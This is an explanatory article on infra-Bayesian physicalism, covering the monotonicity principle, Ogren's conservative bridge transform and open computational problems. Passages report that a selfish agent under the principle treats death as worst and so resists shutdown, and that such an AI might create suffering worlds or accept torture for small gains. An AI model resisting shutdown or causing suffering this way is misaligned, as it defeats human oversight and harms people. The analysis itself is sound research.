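Kosoy and Appel accept this one-sidedness because any description of a world may omit details that depend on further programs. For example, the ignoring world has to run A only if its description includes the variable `total`. If an agent had concluded from the payment alone that A doesn't run, the more detailed description would have proved it wrong.

Under the original transform, more detail can only narrow the possibilities. Kosoy and Appel prove that whenever the finer state determines the coarser one, transforming the finer hypothesis and then discarding the additional detail gives a subset of the transform of the coarser hypothesis. Some details, such as a coin toss that has nothing to do with any program, leave the beliefs about which programs run unchanged.

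### Why more computation can never be worse

An agent of this kind judges each policy by its worst expected loss. Suppose a program represents a person in agony, and the agent assigns a loss of 10 if the world runs it and 0 if not. The transform never rules out that the program runs, so the worst case is 10 whether the agent starts the program or prevents it. If prevention adds any other loss, the agent won't do it. If the agent instead wants a program to run, it can remove the worst case by making sure the program runs.

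In general, the agent behaves as though its loss function L were

L_max(γ, α) = the largest L(γ, α′) over all sets α′ that contain γ and lie within α.

L_max never increases when the world realizes more programs. Kosoy and Appel prove that L and L_max have the same worst-case value for any transformed hypothesis, so one might as well require L to behave this way from the start. This requirement, called the monotonicity principle, means that for given results, realizing more programs can never make things worse.

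Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. A world that gives it neither experience must be at least as bad as any other, and a world that gives it both must be at least as good as any other. The agent may rank red and green in either order, but it can't prefer having neither experience to seeing the red room, however unpleasant.

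For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst outcome, and extra copies of itself never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. For an agent that cares about other things, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and creating another, causally separate world can't make things worse.

Kosoy and Appel suggest a loss function for selfish agents that covers every history the world runs the agent through, treats any missing part of a life as the worst possible, and counts only the best-off copy. Suppose a full life lasts two days, and each bad day adds a loss of 5. A copy that dies after one good day gets 5, because the missing day counts as bad. A copy that lives through two bad days gets 10. A world containing both has a loss of 5, the same as if the second copy had never existed. They call this function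 somewhat arbitrary, but the principle applies to any alternative too.

### Hidden copies of everything bad

In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, David Matolcsi argues that the problem extends beyond physicalism. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about anything it knows nothing about, such as the inside of quarks. Suppose the agent can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. It assumes that quarks are already full of tiny copies of this person suffering in exactly the same way, but not of children eating ice cream, since that would be good. The agent therefore counts the ice cream as a gain and the torture as no additional loss.

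Matolcsi's other assumption is that the badness of identical tortures grows more slowly than their number. If it grows as the square root and a million copies already exist, one more adds only about 0.0005 times as much badness as the first did. The ice cream keeps its full value, so the agent accepts. Infra-Bayesian physicalism goes further and treats running the same program twice as no different from running it once. Summing the badness over copies would avoid the conclusion but would require reworking the theory.

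In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Kosoy replies that the principle follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be simulated somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism assumes this so that hypotheses have natural properties when the agent moves to a finer description. Kosoy conjectures that these properties are important for learning, but doesn't know whether they are necessary.

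This reply narrows the criticism but doesn't answer it for the physicalist theory. Matolcsi points out that an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent soon learns that some things aren't as bad as they could be. For example, it sees that a chair isn't broken and infers that some law protects the chair. Under the original bridge transform, no observation could lead the agent to infer that an unwanted program isn't running.

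Another commenter suggests a different kind of pessimism, in which the agent expects outcomes to drift toward a neutral baseline instead of the worst case. The baseline is what an environment becomes after enough random disturbance. In a world designed to maximize suffering, such an agent would expect random damage to help. The commenter doesn't know how this change would affect the existing proofs.

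### Four responses

Most people can imagine a life or a world that is worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel found it hard to say how their theory should account for this, and offered four responses, roughly in order of plausibility.

The first is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. We had no evolutionary need to think of our own minds as ordinary parts of the world. The theory might then need an addition for Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe, such as a rule for which of several copies "I" will turn out to be.

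The second is that the formalism is wrong. Kosoy and Appel mention a simple way to avoid the problem, which is to keep only the maximal points of the transform, where the world runs as few programs as the hypothesis permits. They warn that this breaks the agreement between coarse and fine descriptions, and they expect it to harm the agent's ability to learn.

The third response reinterprets the preference for death. An agent has never died before, so a reasonable prior gives some probability to an experience after death. Someone who seems to prefer death to agony may just have a prior that favours such an afterlife. The last response is to accept the principle and its consequences.

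About a year later, Kosoy reviewed the theory and still considered this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it. Kosoy had found no new problems and still thought the theory was the best guess about naturalized induction, but every known solution meant accepting something philosophically strange.

Kosoy has since developed the first response into the idea of transcartesian agents. Each physical hypothesis comes with a rule that identifies the actions and observations of one privileged person, the user of an AI. The AI's loss can depend on this person's history in any way, so it doesn't have to satisfy the monotonicity principle. But the rule is a bridge rule, and its length again lowers the hypothesis's prior probability. The AI could come to believe in a simulation that a physicalist would dismiss. Kosoy defends this by arguing that the user, reasoning in the same way,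 would find the simulation just as convincing.

Kosoy and Appel also considered how much harm the principle would do if left in place. An AI with a monotone version of its user's loss function would choose badly between total destruction and something worse, but it would face that choice only after a great deal had gone wrong. It might also create several worlds, some of them terrible, and count only the best. They saw little incentive for this except when an AI serves several people and gives each a world of their own, where the others might fare horribly. Matolcsi strongly rejects the argument that an AI obeying the principle might be acceptable because creating suffering uses resources that could create happiness. The objection seems fair, since the argument depends on what the AI finds worthwhile and not on any aversion to suffering.

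### Ogren's revision

In *non monotonic infra bayesian physicalism* (2025), Marcus Ogren presents a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle, and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. It begins by saying directly which beliefs about running programs are coherent. A computationalist hypothesis Λ is a closed convex set of contributions on pairs (γ, α). It also contains every contribution with smaller weights, and it meets two conditions:

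1. Wherever a contribution in Λ has positive weight, γ is an element of α.
2. If λ is in Λ, then χ((s × id) λ) is in Λ for every map s from Γ to Γ.

The second condition means that an agent can't be confident of a program's result while believing that nothing in the world computes it. If Λ allows weight 1 on "the output is 0, and both outputs are open", it must also allow weight 1 on "the output is 1, and both outputs are open". But Λ can allow "the output is 0, and only 0 is open" without allowing output 1 at all.

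The conditions also link programs to one another. Suppose a program P can return only 0 or 1, and a world runs A only if P returns 1. Whether A runs then reveals P's output, so P must count as running too. If P had more than two possible outputs, it might be only partly realized.

Nothing in the definition requires Λ to allow additional programs to run, so it can include the belief that a program isn't running. To get such beliefs from physics, Ogren defines a conservative bridge transform, and calls the original one liberal. Let one contribution be above another if we can reach it by enlarging sets α, adding weight, or both. The conservative transform then takes four steps:

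1. Apply the liberal transform.
2. Keep only the maximal contributions, which have no others above them.
3. Apply every map s to these and delete weight with χ, as in the second condition.
4. Add all mixtures and limits of the results, and every contribution with smaller weights.

A larger α leaves more results open, so the second step keeps the contributions in which the world runs as little computation as possible. Kosoy interprets this to mean that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

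| Example | Chance that the program runs, liberal | Chance that the program runs, conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp with overlapping colours | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Lamp that is always green, output left open | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Agent that sees a red room with probability 0.7, run on "red room" | 0.7 to 1 | 0.7 |
| A in the constant or counting world | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| A in the calling world | 1 | 1 |

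An agent that uses the conservative transform can prefer a world in which nobody suffers, because preventing the program from running reduces the agent's worst-case loss from 10 to 0. The agent can also care about all of its copies instead of only the best-off one.

The change matters for mindcrime, the harm an agent does by simulating a suffering person in detail. Ogren suggests that a physicalist agent would avoid such simulations and rely on rougher reasoning. Someone who dislikes rain can predict that a thunderstorm will be unpleasant without working out every detail of the experience, and such a partial conclusion doesn't realize the full computation. Under the monotonicity principle, the agent would have no such reason to avoid the simulation, because running it could never make an outcome worse by the agent's values.

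### What is proved and what is lost

Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis once we discard the physical states. The transform is also idempotent, so applying it a second time changes nothing. To apply it again, we treat α itself as the physical state, since α already lists what physics leaves open. In every maximal contribution, the new α then equals the old one, so the same programs run. The liberal transform can change an arbitrary computationalist hypothesis, because it adds cases in which more programs run.

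Every computationalist hypothesis is therefore the conservative transform of some belief about programs and physics, namely the hypothesis itself with α as the state. Ogren also proves that intersections of computationalist hypotheses are computationalist, and describes such properties as weak evidence that the definition is natural.

The 2021 warning still applies to the revision. Ogren gives a counterexample with one program, two possible results and only one physical state. When the agent considers both results possible, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running, but once the agent learns that the result is 1, the transform implies that the program is certainly running. Learning a fact should only rule out possibilities, but here it makes the agent certain of something the transform had previously ruled out.

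Coarse and fine descriptions also disagree in the ignoring world. The conservative transform implies that A isn't running if the state is only the payment, but that A is running if the state also includes `total`. Discarding `total` after the transform doesn't restore agreement, because A still counts as running in the finer version.

If the coarse hypothesis is three bits shorter than the other and both predict the same payments, an agent with a universal prior gives a probability of 8/9 to the claim that A isn't running, and further payments never change this. The agent believes the claim because the simpler theory leaves A out, not because it has observed that A isn't running, though one can defend this as an ordinary preference for simple theories.

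Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still reflects a limit on learning in the revised theory. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that a program isn't running. Without proven bounds on the agent's losses, it is unclear how serious this limit is. Ogren calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest gap in the framework.

The revision also makes learning harder, because once running a program can be bad, an experiment that runs programs can be bad too. An agent that tries to avoid this harm may never experiment enough. Ogren suggests that the agent could disregard such harm if it happens on a single trusted computer. Kosoy has sketched a learning theory with a similar exemption, in which the agent first learns mathematics by running simulations, ignoring their side effects, and only then produces a program that will act in the world. Its beliefs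 about physics stay fixed during the first phase, because an agent that tests physical hypotheses by acting may make a mistake it can't undo.

### Whether "realized" is a fact about the world

An agent that is certain of a program's result must count every world as running that program, so realization seems to depend on what the agent knows.

Kosoy and Appel have a partial answer. The agent is part of the physical world, so if it knows that 7 × 9 is 63, something in its memory depends on that result and the world has computed it. A second agent who knows that the first reasons correctly should agree that the world has computed it. They conclude that realization may be objective after all, but leave open whether one can prove that physicalist agents must agree about it. They want a proof partly because an AI and its user can't minimize the same loss if they disagree about which programs run.

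The argument holds only for worlds that contain the agent. If an agent works out A's output, the counting world is also classified as running A, although the agent's memory isn't part of that world and nothing there depends on A. Only the agent's knowledge has changed, so whether a hypothetical world is running A still seems to be subjective.

The choice of transform affects how badly two observers can disagree. Suppose one observer's hypothesis refines another's, meaning that it allows only some of the contributions the other allows. With the liberal transform, the less-informed observer has already allowed whatever the better-informed one concludes. Ogren's counterexample shows that with the conservative transform, two observers of the same state can disagree completely, one certain that the program runs and the other certain that it doesn't. The liberal transform avoids this contradiction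 only because it never rules out that a program is running.

Kosoy later renamed the theory "formal computational realism" and said it could even be seen as a rejection of physicalism. In this view, a physical theory has no meaning unless it is combined with beliefs about computable mathematics. This fits the examples above, where the physical state alone never determines which programs run.

### Computing the transform

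If the sets of results and physical states are finite and finitely many linear inequalities describe the hypothesis, a computer can apply the definition directly. Each map s adds finitely many linear constraints on the weights, so finding the greatest probability that a program is unrealized is a linear programming problem, which standard methods solve exactly.

But the number of weights grows very quickly with the number of maps. Three programs with one-bit outputs give 1,024 pairs (γ, α) for each physical state. With ten such programs, the number of pairs has 311 digits. The conservative transform also requires finding the maximal contributions, for which Ogren gives no algorithm.

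Kosoy and Appel prove that one can compute the transform without considering any program whose result follows from the results of others, or any combination of results that the hypothesis excludes. For an agent separate from its environment, they give a formula for the answer, so one doesn't need to check the maps. How hard the transform is to compute in general is an open problem, and it matters for any agent with limited time.

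With infinite sets, a small change in the hypothesis can also cause a large change in the transform, which does not happen with finite sets. Suppose a lamp can have any brightness, and it is brighter by 1/n when the program returns 1 than when it returns 0. For every n, the brightness reveals the output, so the program must run. In the limit the two brightnesses are equal, and the program need not run. An agent that knows the hypothesis only approximately may therefore be unable to tell whether the program must run.

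Kosoy has proposed restricting the maps s when there are infinitely many programs. Each program's new result may depend on only finitely many old results, and each old result may affect only finitely many new ones.

A universal prior also brings back the halting problem, because it includes worlds that call A only after some other program halts. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by fixing a finite time horizon, but that leaves out most of the worlds in a universal prior.

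There is also no agreed universal prior over physicalist hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel listed finding a natural one as an open problem. Kosoy has since sketched a candidate in which each hypothesis is a machine that can query two oracles, one giving the correct results γ and the other giving alternative results γ′. The machine outputs whether the physical state rules out γ′, but it may output "yes" only if it has queried at least one program on which the oracles disagree.
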